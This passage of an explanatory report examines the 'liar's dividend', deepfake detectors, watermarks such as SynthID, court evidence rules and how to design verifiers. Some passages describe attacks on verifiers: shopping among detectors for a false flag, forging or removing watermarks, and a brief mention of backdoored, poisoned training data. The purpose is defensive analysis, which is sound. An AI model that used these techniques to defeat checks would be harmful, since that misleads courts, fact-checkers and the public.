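Schiff and colleagues also had some participants read a fact-check that rejected the politician's false claim. The claim raised support by 0.08 standard deviations among participants who didn't read the fact-check, but by close to zero among those who did. This is encouraging, though the gain was small to begin with. The result also comes from a scandal reported in text, and participants had no choice about seeing the correction. Outside an experiment, many people would never see it or would distrust whoever wrote it.

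All these figures come from what Americans said they would do a few minutes after reading about politicians no longer in office. A current leader could repeat the denial for weeks with help from friendly media, which might increase the dividend, but voters also have firmer opinions about current leaders. The experiments also predate the video generators people use now. Someone who has watched dozens of convincing fake clips might respond differently to a politician who says a video is fake.

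### Newer evidence on video

Grohmann and colleagues tested video again in early 2024 with 182 people in Germany, most of them students. Participants watched one of two real clips of American state politicians slurring their words, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology or a false statement that the clip was a deepfake.

Those who read the false statement rated the politician's leadership ability about 1.2 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated the clip as more likely to have been manipulated, by 1.1 points for one politician and 0.8 for the other. Grohmann and colleagues call this clear evidence of a liar's dividend for video.

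In Grohmann and colleagues' experiment, lying clearly worked better than apologising. But a politician who apologises for being drunk at work also confirms it, so the gap may be largely due to the confession. The experiment did not include silence or a plain denial for comparison. Their own analysis supports this explanation, since the belief that the clip was manipulated accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings.

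A short written statement changed how people judged a genuine video. For one politician, the average rating moved from almost exactly undecided to leaning towards "manipulated". But those participants knew little about the people in the clips and had no stake in their careers. Voters who know a politician's voice and habits could be harder to fool.

In July 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol responded to a leaked recording of a conversation by posting that AI had generated it. Mohamed, who reports that the recording was authentic, examined 105 of the most-liked comments on the post. About 91% expressed distrust of Ardol's post and 2% expressed trust. Distrustful commenters most often argued that AI could not have produced the recording's overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang. Others cited Ardol's reputation.

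The most-liked replies to a politician's post aren't a fair sample of the public, and people who quietly believed Ardol had little reason to comment. Still, the audience for this denial was clearly hostile. The argument about overlapping voices is also getting weaker, because it depended on what AI couldn't do in 2023.

A denial can help the person who makes it even if it persuades nobody. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which is about the International Criminal Court, points out that a commander who calls a video fake may delay the proceedings or force an expensive argument between experts. Surveys of public opinion can't measure this benefit. It may also be the easiest form of the liar's dividend to obtain, because the claim only has to be plausible enough for a court to look into it.

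### Do warnings make real evidence less believable?

Chesney and Citron's prediction about public education has some support. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) ran two online experiments in which they told some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The information didn't help people spot manipulated videos, but it made them more likely to think the videos were fake, including the real ones.

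*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports a more complicated pattern. In one experiment, an actor playing a local official admitted to taking a bribe. In another, an actor playing a vegan influencer admitted to eating meat. Some participants saw a deepfake of the confession, while others saw real footage, sometimes after a false warning that it was a deepfake.

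The table shows the average ratings of people who saw the real footage. The scale ran from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes).

| Warning before the real video | Official guilty? | Official's video fake? | Influencer guilty? | Influencer's video fake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | 0.33 | 2.00 | −0.60 |
| Deepfakes exist | 1.49 | −0.18 | Not tested | Not tested |
| This video is a deepfake (false) | 1.29 | 0.97 | 1.56 | −0.39 |

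The general warning made people less sure that the official was guilty, but it didn't make them more likely to call the video fake. They seem to have given the video less weight as evidence. The false warning about the specific video raised suspicion of the official's video but had no clear effect on suspicion of the influencer's. Each group had only about 40 to 60 people, so the study could easily have missed moderate effects.

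Even after the false warning, people on average still thought that both characters had done what they confessed to. Participants who saw an actual deepfake with the same warning also leaned towards guilt, so people seem to have discounted the warning whether or not it was right. A liar who gets a genuine video flagged may therefore benefit less than expected, and an honest person shown in a deepfake may get less protection from a correct warning.

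In an experiment with 1,250 people in the UK, Spearing and colleagues also found that a warning made a deepfake accusation against a politician much less convincing but didn't eliminate its influence. They showed participants no genuine accusations, so they couldn't measure how much a mistaken warning would help a guilty politician.

### Do AI labels have the same effect?

Platforms increasingly label individual items as AI-generated instead of issuing general warnings. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which such labels lowered belief in the claims implied by AI images, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. But all of those images were misleading, so lower belief was the right response.

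In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the EU and the US. Each post paired a true or false claim with an AI-made or human-made image, and the four combinations appeared equally often. One group saw no labels, a second saw correct labels on all the AI images, and a third saw labels that were wrong on one in three posts.

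Labels helped people reject false claims with AI images, but only slightly. People judged these posts correctly 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. Labels also made people less willing to believe true claims with AI images and more willing to believe false claims with human-made photographs. People apparently took the label as a sign of whether the claim was true, although it only described how the image was made.

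The posts most relevant to the liar's dividend are true claims with genuine photographs. Labels on other posts didn't significantly change belief in these, and people in the group with faulty labels weren't significantly worse at judging them than people in the group with correct labels. Each person saw only two wrongly labelled posts of this kind, so the experiment would probably have missed a modest effect.

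Labels also don't seem to make people worry more about everything else they read. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income, with or without a note that ChatGPT had written it. The note lowered the article's accuracy rating by 0.16 points on a 5-point scale. It didn't increase concern about misinformation in online news or change support for the policy. The sample was large and representative, and the results suggest that an AI label mostly affects the item it is attached to, so labels look less risky than general warnings about deepfakes.

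### Can a verifier shrink the dividend?

In principle, a good detector should settle the dispute. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as a calculation. A genuine recording has passed a detector, and a careful viewer works out how likely it is to be fake anyway. That probability is the amount of doubt a liar can exploit:

doubt = fakes that pass ÷ (fakes that pass + genuine recordings that pass)

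Suppose viewers believe that 100 of every 1,000 recordings are fake, and the detector flags 70% of fakes (TPR) and 1% of genuine recordings (FPR). It will pass 30 fakes and 891 genuine recordings. The table shows how much a viewer should doubt a genuine recording in this case and some others.

| Situation | Doubt about a genuine recording |
|---|---|
| There is no detector | 10% |
| The detector passes it | 3% |
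| The detector passes it, but half of the fakes it would have caught now evade it | 7% |
| The detector passes it, but it has no credential and 80% of genuine recordings do | 14% |
| The detector wrongly flags it | 89% |

When the detector passes the recording, doubt about it falls by two thirds, but evasion reverses about half of that reduction. People who get fakes past a detector therefore also help people who lie about real recordings, even if neither group knows of the other.

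Credentials remove doubt about signed recordings if nobody can forge the credentials, but they increase doubt about unsigned recordings. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes this as a penalty for not signing. A newspaper can bear that penalty. A bystander who films a police beating on an old phone may have no way to sign the recording, and a guilty person would want to deny exactly that kind of evidence.

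The calculation assumes that people weigh evidence sensibly and trust the detector's stated error rates, but they may do neither. In the label experiment, 49% of participants who saw only correct labels said they had the impression that some human-made images were falsely labeled as AI. The question itself may have suggested the idea, but a detector can't settle many disputes if half of its audience wrongly suspects it of mistakes. Chesney and Citron likewise doubted that detection software would persuade people with strong biases.

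The fact-checking result is the closest to direct evidence that a verdict can reduce the liar's dividend. However, a fact-check includes reasons and comes from a named organisation, while a detector may output only a percentage.

### Can a verifier enlarge it?

The last row of the table is the most worrying. Only 1% of genuine recordings end up there by chance, so the detector still reduces the average doubt across all genuine recordings from 10% to about 4%. But a liar can try to get a genuine recording falsely flagged and, if that works, can say that a machine found it to be fake rather than only that it might be fake.

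Someone accused on the basis of a genuine recording can keep trying detectors until one wrongly flags it as fake. If ten detectors each have a false positive rate of 5% and make their mistakes independently, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will flag the recording. Real detectors make some of the same mistakes, which would lower that figure. An audience that saw all ten results would rightly dismiss a single flag, but the accused has no reason to publish the other nine. Someone with more skill could forge an AI watermark on a genuine photograph instead of relying on a detector's mistake.

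Schiff and colleagues note that in many real disputes, experts couldn't reach a firm conclusion and detectors proved unreliable. That makes the technical excuse plausible but doesn't show that it works. The nearest experimental evidence comes from Clark and Lewandowsky, whose false warnings raised suspicion of one real video but not clearly of the other. The characters in the videos had confessed on camera and never denied anything afterwards.

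None of these experiments showed the same people a genuine recording, a false denial and a detector's verdict. A fairly simple experiment could have everyone watch the same real video and read the same claim that it was a deepfake, then show different groups a verdict supporting the claim, a verdict contradicting it or no verdict. If a mistaken verdict raised support for the liar by more than a correct one lowered it, even a detector that was usually right could leave liars better off, depending on how often they managed to get a mistaken verdict.

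## Detector verdicts in news disputes and courts

Suppose a viewer thinks a video clip is 90% likely to be real, and then a detector labels it fake. The detector flags 5% of real clips and 60% of fakes. Out of 1,000 clips like this one, 900 would be real, and the detector would flag 45 of them, along with 60 of the 100 fakes. Since 45 of the 105 flagged clips would be real, the viewer should now think the clip is about 43% likely to be real.

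Suppose someone who wants to discredit real clips can get the detector to flag them 60% of the time. It then flags real and fake clips equally often, so a flag carries no information and the viewer should still think the clip is 90% likely to be real. But a viewer who doesn't know about the attack will lower their estimate to 43%.

| Share of real clips the detector flags | Correct belief that a flagged clip is real | Belief of a viewer who assumes the share is 5% |
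|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43% | 43% |
| 20% | 75% | 43% |
| 60% | 90% | 43% |
| 100% | 94% | 43% |

In the last row, a flag is weak evidence that the clip is real, because the detector flags every real clip but not every fake.

Most clips aren't worth attacking. If attackers target one real clip in ten, the detector flags 10.5% of real clips overall, and a flag should lower the viewer's belief that the clip is real to 61%. The share of real clips targeted is probably higher among disputed clips, since someone has a reason to discredit them. A flag therefore deserves less weight when the person presenting it benefits from the clip being flagged, even if the detector usually works well.

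Researchers have deliberately made detectors flag innocent texts and photographs in the laboratory. Those experiments don't show whether anyone has done this in a real dispute, and most of the news cases below involve accidents.

### Mistakes by Google's watermark checker

In January 2026 Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong looking composed during her arrest. Less than an hour later the White House posted an image of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong was in tears. Reporters asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, to check the White House image for Google's SynthID watermark. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* describes the three answers they got.

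In the first test, the answer was that Google's AI had probably generated or altered the image, and The Intercept published a story saying so. A few hours later, Gemini called the same image an authentic photograph, described Levy Armstrong as stoic, and didn't mention SynthID. In the third test, the answer was that Google's AI had not made the image.

Google couldn't reproduce the first answer, and The Intercept hadn't kept the exact wording of its question. Outsiders had no easy way to check for the watermark themselves, so they couldn't tell whether the first answer was a false alarm or the third was a miss.

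The reporters had other evidence that someone had doctored the image, including Noem's version and a statement from Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was at the arrest, that she hadn't cried. The White House didn't dispute the doctoring and replied, "The memes will continue." Only the claim that Google's AI had doctored the image depended on the tool, and that claim is still in doubt.

In July 2026 the fact-checking site Lead Stories found a more specific fault in Gemini, which could repeat its verdict on one file when asked about another in the same chat. In *Warning*, co-founder Schenk describes opening four chats and uploading one real and one AI-made file to each. Gemini repeated its first verdict in all four. His colleagues got the same result with other files. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the problem.

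Schenk suspects that the fault lay in how the chatbot passed on the detector's results. If so, Google could have tested the watermark decoder thoroughly without finding the fault. The same fault doesn't readily explain The Intercept's results, because Gemini gave different verdicts on files that the reporters uploaded together.

While the fault lasted, anyone could have taken a genuine screenshot of a false verdict without altering the picture, though Schenk doesn't report that anyone did.

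Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported in October that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted them denied this, though they had an interest in doing so, and some may not have realised that an app they used edits pictures with AI. But Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests that at least some of the verdicts were wrong.

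### When the watermark worked

In July 2026, an image of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, covered in tubes, spread on Reddit and X. The picture was plausible because McConnell had gone to hospital in June and had hardly appeared in public since. The fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in the image, which had survived screenshots and reposting.

The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* calls this the system's first major success. The Intercept had already mentioned in January that SynthID exposed a fake picture of the arrest of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, so this may not have been the first. Watermarks work best in cases like this one, where the picture's maker used a tool that adds them and a fact-checker needs to show that the picture is fake.

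A viewer learns much more from finding a watermark than from not finding one. Suppose a decoder flags 0.1% of unmarked images, and half of all fakes have a watermark it can find. If a viewer thinks an image is 90% likely to be real, a flag should lower that to about 2%, while a pass should raise it only to about 95%. But if software faults or forgery raised the false-flag rate to 1%, a flagged image would still have a 15% chance of being real.

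In October 2026 Google opened a public website for checking images and videos, so people no longer have to ask a chatbot. The site recognises only content from the tools of Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, according to *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026). Novak also used Gemini to create a picture of Donald Trump and the politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, a McDonald's character. Gemini described the picture as a real photograph of the two men to which someone had added Grimace, but the whole picture was AI-made.

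Novak's example shows why it helps to separate the watermark result from a chatbot's commentary on it. Other chatbots are unreliable on such questions too. In August, Full Fact reported that several models had given it misinformation about fake content online, even after Full Fact had published articles about that content.

### A detector score used against a real video

In early 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, false rumours spread that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. He posted a video of himself drinking coffee in a café. Some X users replied with a result from Hive, a commercial detector, that gave a 96.9% probability that the video was AI-generated, and said this proved he was dead.

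Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, report that the video was genuine. Other pictures and videos from the same café matched it. Someone had apparently applied a filter or light edit that slightly blurred the background, which seems to have caused the false verdict.

Staff at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested Hive and four other detectors on 15 genuine news photographs related to the war. They then used AI to make two altered versions of each photograph. One version only improved the lighting and blurred the background, while the other changed the photograph's meaning, for instance by showing a ship sinking.

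| Detector | Genuine photos flagged | Lightly edited photos flagged | Photos with a changed meaning flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 40% | 93% | 80% |
| ZeroGPT | 20% | 80% | 93% |
| AI or Not | 7% | 87% | 100% |
| Hive | 0% | 27% | 60% or 73% |
| Sightengine | 0% | 27% | 33% |

NewsGuard gives two inconsistent figures for Hive in the last column, 9 images out of 15 and 73%.

Hive flagged none of the 15 unedited photographs, but that sample is too small to rule out a true false positive rate as high as 18%. It also flagged 27% of the lightly edited ones. If a viewer is 90% sure that a picture shows a real event but thinks someone may have lightly edited it, a Hive flag should lower that only to about 80%. The X users treated the 96.9% score as if it were the probability that Netanyahu hadn't been in the café.

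The detectors weren't necessarily wrong about the lightly edited pictures, since AI had altered them. ScamAI's co-founder told NewsGuard that the company deliberately classifies such images as AI-manipulated. That definition is defensible for a detector, but a person arguing about whether an event happened will read the verdict as an answer to that question. At least one tool also disagreed with the rest on 35 of the 45 pictures, so someone who wanted a particular verdict could usually have found a tool that gave it.

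### Has anyone caused a false verdict on purpose?

None of these cases documents a deliberate attack on a verdict. The Netanyahu video comes closest, because people used a false verdict to discredit a genuine recording. But there's no evidence that anyone edited the clip to fool Hive, and some people who shared the score may have believed it.

An attack would be hard to document. An investigator would need the original file, the altered file, the detector's results for both, and some evidence of why the person made the change. A blurred background looks the same whether someone added it for appearance or to trigger a detector. So the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare.

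Sophisticated attacks on detectors may well be rare. A person who tries several detectors may get a false verdict for free, and has reason to pay for a sophisticated attack only if that fails.

The cases show that detectors give false verdicts in real disputes, and they show several ways this happens. They don't show how often, because journalists write about surprising failures and rarely about correct verdicts. NewsGuard counted both successes and failures, but it chose only 15 photographs, all from one war. A better estimate would need a random sample of the pictures people submit to a checker, and some other way to establish the truth about each one. Google and the other companies could draw such a sample from their own records more easily than outsiders.

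### Claims of fakery in court

Courts are used to arguments about whether evidence is authentic, and so far they have mostly rejected unsupported claims of fakery. In the Ontario case of *R. v. Medow*, prosecutors accused a man of impersonating a police officer and assaulting a real one during a traffic stop. The officer's body camera and a camera in his car recorded the encounter. According to CANTECH Law's *That's not me, that's a deepfake!* (2026), the man suggested that the footage was altered or a deepfake, as part of a police conspiracy to frame him.

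The judge, Brock Jones, accepted that deepfake technology exists and is improving, but rejected the claims about this footage because the man had no support for them. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, contrasts this with another Ontario ruling, *R. v. Cheng*, in which the judge agreed that the possibility of manipulated electronic records was a reason to weigh the exhibits carefully. General doubt can therefore affect how a judge treats evidence, even when it isn't enough to exclude it.

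American judges have also limited what lawyers can say about fakery. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The defendant won, and the judge reversed the judgment. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a decision to stop a defendant from showing the jury how easy it is to fake a text message, because the defence hadn't connected the demonstration to the messages in the case.

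A jury may still be swayed before a judge intervenes. The defence in the Troy case won at trial, although nobody can tell whether the claim about the videos was the reason. The plaintiff had to go back to court to undo the result, which helps a defendant who wants delay.

Many US federal judges seem to share this scepticism. A survey of judges, released by the Federal Judicial Center in March 2026, found that objecting with only the word "deepfake" would fail in most federal courtrooms, according to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*.

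In all these cases, the person alleging a fake had no supporting evidence. A harder case would be one where someone falsely claims that a genuine recording is a deepfake and a detector result supports the claim. Neither these rulings nor the survey experiments on false denials covered that situation.

Courts also face the opposite problem of recognising fakes. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California court found that videos submitted as evidence appeared to be AI-generated, and it ended the case as a punishment. In September 2026, a New Hampshire jury acquitted the influencer Jaxen Cole in the state's first deepfake prosecution. In *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, Sandle (2026) presents the acquittal as a sign of how hard it is to prove that content is AI-generated. It may be, but juries acquit for many reasons, so one acquittal isn't strong evidence.

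### Rules for challenging evidence

In US federal courts, a party who wants to use a recording normally needs only enough evidence for a jury to reasonably find that it is what the party says it is. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out a draft rule, 901(c), that would change this when someone alleges a deepfake. It has two steps:

1. The challenger must present enough evidence to support a finding that generative AI fabricated the recording, at least in part.
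2. If the challenger does, the party offering the recording must show that it is more likely than not authentic.

The first step stops challengers who offer no evidence beyond their claim that a clip is fake. The draft doesn't specify whether a detector's flag is enough evidence to pass this step. In the example at the start of this section, a flag raises the probability that the clip is fake from 10% to 57%. A judge who accepted the detector's stated error rates might therefore decide that a jury could reasonably find fabrication. But a judge who suspected that the challenger had tried several detectors or tampered with the file might keep the estimate close to 10% and reject the challenge.

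The committee has also drafted Rule 707, which would apply the standards for expert testimony to AI output that a party offers at trial without an expert. The party would ordinarily still need an expert to explain how the system works. In its notes, the committee tells judges to consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances and whether independent evaluators have tested it.

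That should keep most bare detector scores away from juries. But judges aren't bound by most evidence rules when deciding whether something is admissible, so a score too unreliable to show a jury might still persuade a judge to open an inquiry into a genuine recording.

The party offering the recording would then have to do more than usual to show that it is real. According to the committee's notes, a witness who knows about the recording will not ordinarily be enough, since that witness could also be fooled. In the example, though, the party wouldn't need much more evidence. After one flag, the clip is still 43% likely to be real. If a second detector with the same error rates but independent mistakes passed the clip, that would rise to 64%. A second detector that shared the first one's weaknesses would help less, and the party would need other evidence, such as a recording from a second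 camera.

In May 2026 the committee decided to keep the deepfake rule in reserve. Only fifteen judges in the survey said they had dealt with deepfake issues, which would be 1.6% of the 931 judges Esquire Solutions says were surveyed. According to testimony published by U.S. Courts in January, the committee's reporter had found no reported case discussing a deepfake offered as evidence.

These numbers support waiting, but they can't include fakes that nobody recognised. A majority of the judges surveyed wanted a rule anyway, according to Baker Botts' *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* (2026). The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to discuss whether either rule was needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest.

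The Canadian Judicial Council has instead issued guidance on how judges should apply existing law. According to a summary by Lee, a lawyer, judges may treat a detector's result as an aid but not as proof, and a party who relies on one should have an expert explain its method and error rates. The guidance also distinguishes between an unchanged file and real content. Storage records can show that nobody changed a file after a device saved it, but not that the content was real when the device recorded it.

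Someone who alleges a deepfake needs evidence too. Lee's examples include unexplained edits, gaps in the file's history and missing originals. A missing original seems like a weak reason for suspicion, because people often replace their phones and delete old files.

### A detector for Canadian courts

Maura Grossman, a computer scientist and lawyer at the University of Waterloo, says that by the time a dispute reaches court, the original file is often gone, and the copy has lost its metadata and been compressed by social media sites. She and Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto are leading a two-year project to build a free, open-source tool that helps courts recognise AI-generated evidence.

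*An AI safety solution network is designing a framework* (Wilbur, 2026) describes a team that is collecting real documents and images, pairing them with closely matched fakes, and training models to tell them apart. The resulting tool should give a confidence score and point to specific problems, such as inconsistent shadows or time stamps. The team also plans contests in which outsiders try to get forged material past it.

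The current version combines several algorithms, which vote on whether an item is AI-generated. Voting can help a lot if the algorithms make different mistakes. Suppose five detectors each flag 5% of real clips and 60% of fakes, as in the earlier example, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote would flag only about 0.1% of real clips and 68% of fakes.

However, Grossman told reporters in October 2026 that she had tried the system twice in real situations, and both times the algorithms disagreed too much to be useful. The Canadian Press' *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'* (2026) reports that she has found the task "almost daunting".

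Two attempts can't show how often the tool would fail. Some disagreement between detectors is normal. The five imaginary detectors above would disagree on 91% of fakes, even though a majority vote works well. But that calculation assumes the detectors make errors independently, which is the hardest condition to meet in practice. If compression removes the traces that several algorithms look for, they may all miss the same fake. A tool that returns no clear answer is at least safer than one that confidently returns a wrong answer, because it gives neither side a verdict to present to the judge.

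Grossman now expects the tool to be one part of a solution that also needs regulation and public education. She wants it to help people in places like family court, where one parent might offer a recording of the other screaming at the children and neither can afford an expert. But she says somebody will still have to testify about why they reached their conclusion, and in those cases there may be nobody qualified to do it.

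## Designing verifiers that hold up under reliance

A verifier is robust under reliance if its error rates stay acceptable once people can gain from its errors. An ordinary accuracy test can't show this, because nobody has tailored the test items to fool the verifier. Acceptable rates depend on the use. A rate of false flags that is acceptable in a photo app would be intolerable in misconduct hearings.

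Designers can often make an attack cost more than it earns, even though they can't stop every attacker. In the earlier example, a $50 attack works 30% of the time and gains $1,000 when it succeeds. Even if the verdict always decides the outcome, that attack loses money on average once its success rate falls below 5% or its cost exceeds $300. Making attacks unprofitable won't deter someone who wants to discredit one particular photograph at any price.

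### How Google designed SynthID for attackers

Google's image watermark, SynthID, is a useful example because its developers explain what they tried to protect and what they gave up. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible, so they aimed to make the most important attacks as difficult and expensive as they could.

The system has an encoder, which slightly changes a finished picture to add the mark, and a decoder, which later checks for it. The mark carries a payload, a short hidden message that can identify which model or customer produced the picture. Training rewards the pair for correct verdicts, even on pictures with ordinary edits, and for keeping the mark invisible. These goals conflict because a more visible mark survives more editing and can hold more data.

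An attacker may want to remove the mark from an AI image or forge it on a real photograph. Both are easier with the decoder's code, which lets the attacker search directly for tiny changes that reverse the result. An attacker who sees only the results has to experiment or train a substitute decoder. Having the same picture with and without the mark also helps, because the difference between them reveals the pattern. Google can keep the unmarked versions of its own images private and limit how often people query the decoder.

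In October 2025, only trusted testers could use the decoder through Google's verification service, but a year later the company opened a public website for it. Anyone can now check whether an altered picture still gets flagged. Query limits can slow such experiments but can't prevent them.

To stop people from moving a watermark between pictures, Google makes SynthID's pattern depend on the picture. Training penalises marks that still work after being transferred to different content. This targets the kind of copying that defeated the semantic watermarks tested in Bochum, though the main results don't report how often copying still succeeds against SynthID.

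A flaw in the encoder is more serious than one in the decoder, because Google can update the decoder at any time but can't change the marks on pictures people have already downloaded. Each improved encoder also adds a version that the decoder must look for, while the old versions keep their weaknesses. If Google ran ten separate checks, each with a 0.1% false positive rate and independent errors, about 1% of unmarked pictures would trigger at least one.

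Gowal and colleagues also explored keeping a database with a compact numerical summary of each generated image. An image would count as Google's only if it had the right payload and resembled a stored entry. A news photograph with a copied mark would normally match no entry.

Such a database costs money to run, and it makes more false matches as it grows. Suppose an unrelated picture has a 1 in 10 billion chance of matching any given entry. With a billion entries, about 10% of unrelated pictures would match at least one, and with ten billion, about 63% would. Google would have to delete old entries, and it could then no longer confirm the images they came from.

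The published tests used 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of everyday edit, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The version of SynthID that Google offers to partners recognised 99.98% of marked pictures after edits of random strength and 99.72% after the most severe ones. The best of the seven rival models recognised 90.6% and 83.4%. Google was testing its own product, but the gap is large. The edits weren't designed to defeat the decoder, so the tests measure resistance to ordinary editing better than resistance to deliberate attack.

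### Declining to give a verdict

A verifier doesn't have to give a verdict on every item. It can abstain when the evidence is unclear, and SynthID's developers use p-values to decide when that is. The decoder gives the new image a score and compares it with the scores of n calibration images that are known to have no watermark:

p = (1 + number of calibration images scoring at least as high) ÷ (n + 1)

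If there are 999 calibration images and none scores as high as the new one, p is 1 ÷ 1,000, or 0.001. If the new image is also unmarked and comes from the same kind of source, each of the 1,000 images is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that it's the new one is 1 in 1,000. Flagging an image only when p is 0.001 or less therefore keeps the false positive rate to 0.1%.

With n calibration images, the p-value cannot be smaller than 1 ÷ (n + 1), so a false positive rate of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 images.

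Gowal and colleagues calculate a second p-value by comparing the image with watermarked images. It is small when the image scores lower than almost all of them. A simple rule would be for the decoder to give a verdict only when exactly one p-value is small. If both are small, the image doesn't look like either group, perhaps because someone has tampered with it. If neither is small, the image could belong to either group.

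Even without an attacker, the guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets a developer might have collected, as Bates, Candès and colleagues show in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021). With 999 images and a cutoff of 0.001, about 1 set in 20 would give an actual false positive rate above 0.3%. They offer stricter p-values whose guarantee holds for at least a chosen share of developers, such as 95%, but these can miss more of the items a developer wants to catch.

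A more serious problem is the assumption that new images resemble the calibration set, because a forger deliberately violates it. The forger alters a photograph that has no genuine watermark so that it scores like a watermarked image. Both p-values will then support the wrong verdict, and the decoder won't abstain. Adding edited pictures to the calibration set helps, but only with edits that the developer anticipated.

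Abstaining also leaves the decision to someone else. It may help a person who falsely claims that a real video is fake, because they often need only an inconclusive result, which is probably easier to cause than a false verdict.

### Does a second check help?

If two checks each miss 10% of fakes and their misses are independent, 1% of fakes (10% × 10%) get past both. But if half of each check's misses come from a blind spot they share, about 5% get past both. A third check with the same blind spot would hardly lower that figure.

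The second check also affects the false positive rate. The table assumes that each check flags 1% of genuine items and that these false flags are independent.

| Rule | Fakes missed | Genuine items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Use one check | 10% | 1% |
| Flag if either check does, independent misses | 1% | 2% |
| Flag if either check does, half of misses shared | 5% | 2% |
| Flag only if both checks do, independent misses | 19% | 0.01% |

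A university that punishes students over flagged work should prefer to act only when both checks flag it, while a newspaper deciding whether to publish a picture might prefer to investigate if either check does. SynthID's database follows the first rule, since a forger would have to pass both the decoder and the database check.

Layering has become official policy in the EU. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), the final code of practice on marking AI content states that no single technique is currently good enough. Companies that sign the code must use at least two layers where necessary, such as metadata and a watermark. Freshfields, another law firm, notes an exception for free-form text, which can't carry metadata. Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026) reports a similar warning from Microsoft that relying more deeply on any one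 method risks misleading the public.

Websites strip metadata, while heavy editing damages watermarks, so accidental failures of the two may be close to independent. If each check misses 10% of images in an ordinary test, only about 1% would then get past both. But a person who wants to hide an image's origin can remove the metadata every time, leaving only the watermark and a 10% miss rate. An ordinary test can therefore greatly underestimate how often the two checks miss deliberate concealment.

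### Testing with opponents who adapt

A deployed verifier usually applies one threshold to everything it checks, and Gowal and colleagues criticise earlier watermark studies for neglecting this. Suppose blurring lowers every picture's score, whether or not it has a watermark. A tester who resets the threshold for blurred pictures may find that the decoder works just as well as before. In use, the decoder has no information about which pictures were blurred, so it would apply the usual threshold and miss many watermarks.

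A good test also needs opponents who know about the defence and change their methods to beat it. The detectors for traces of watermark removal were almost perfect until their developers altered some images to fool one of them. Google had testers look for attacks on SynthID and added those attacks to an automated benchmark for later versions. For reward models, developers can measure exposure, which accounts for how often the policy uses each trick.

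Testing like this requires roughly as much time and access as a real attacker would have, and a good result can still be misleading. If testers make 300 independent attempts to fool a verifier and all fail, the true success rate could still be 1%. An attacker who can make 1,000 attempts at that rate is almost certain to succeed. Someone may also invent a better attack the following month.

Even determined testers are unlikely to find a backdoor if they don't know its trigger. Developers can reduce that risk by recording who supplied each part of the training data. If one supplier turns out to be dishonest, they can remove that supplier's data and retrain. But a named supplier can still sell poisoned data, and BenchDoor data would pass a check of its source if the developer trusted its publisher. Strict rules about sources would also exclude much of the public data that deepfake detector developers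 depend on, and a detector trained on less data may make more ordinary mistakes.

### Limiting the damage from a wrong verdict

An institution can also make a verifier less attractive to attack by relying on it less. But people then have to gather other evidence, which is the work they hoped the verifier would save them.

Random rechecks are cheaper. Suppose that, in the $50 example, the institution carefully rechecks one in five of the items that pass, always catches the cheats among them, and imposes a penalty worth $5,000 to the attacker. An attack that passes the verifier is then worth, on average, 0.8 × $1,000 − 0.2 × $5,000 = −$200, even before subtracting its cost. Without the penalty, it would still be worth $800, far more than it costs. But a heavier penalty does more harm to anyone wrongly caught, so the recheck has to be much more accurate than the verifier.

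Appeals help people whom a verifier has wrongly flagged if someone new decides the case and looks at different evidence. Running the same detector again will usually give the same result. Appeals don't catch fakes that pass, because nobody who benefits from a false pass will appeal it.

Appeals can also take a lot of time. If a tenth of the assessments that Washington State University checked in one term were AI-written, a detector with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag about 11,700 assessments. If students appealed every flag and each appeal took an hour, that term's appeals would take about 11,700 hours of work, nearly 90% of it on correct flags. A university that doesn't have the staff time for this should probably flag fewer students.

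Revocation lets the owner of a verifier withdraw trust from a credential after something has gone wrong. It works best when the owner can revoke only a few credentials, whereas Nikon had to cancel every certificate. SynthID's payload could help, because if someone learned to forge one customer's mark, Google could stop trusting that payload and keep the rest. If the encoder were at fault, Google would have to choose between accepting forgeries and no longer recognising the images that encoder had marked.

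### Checking a certificate

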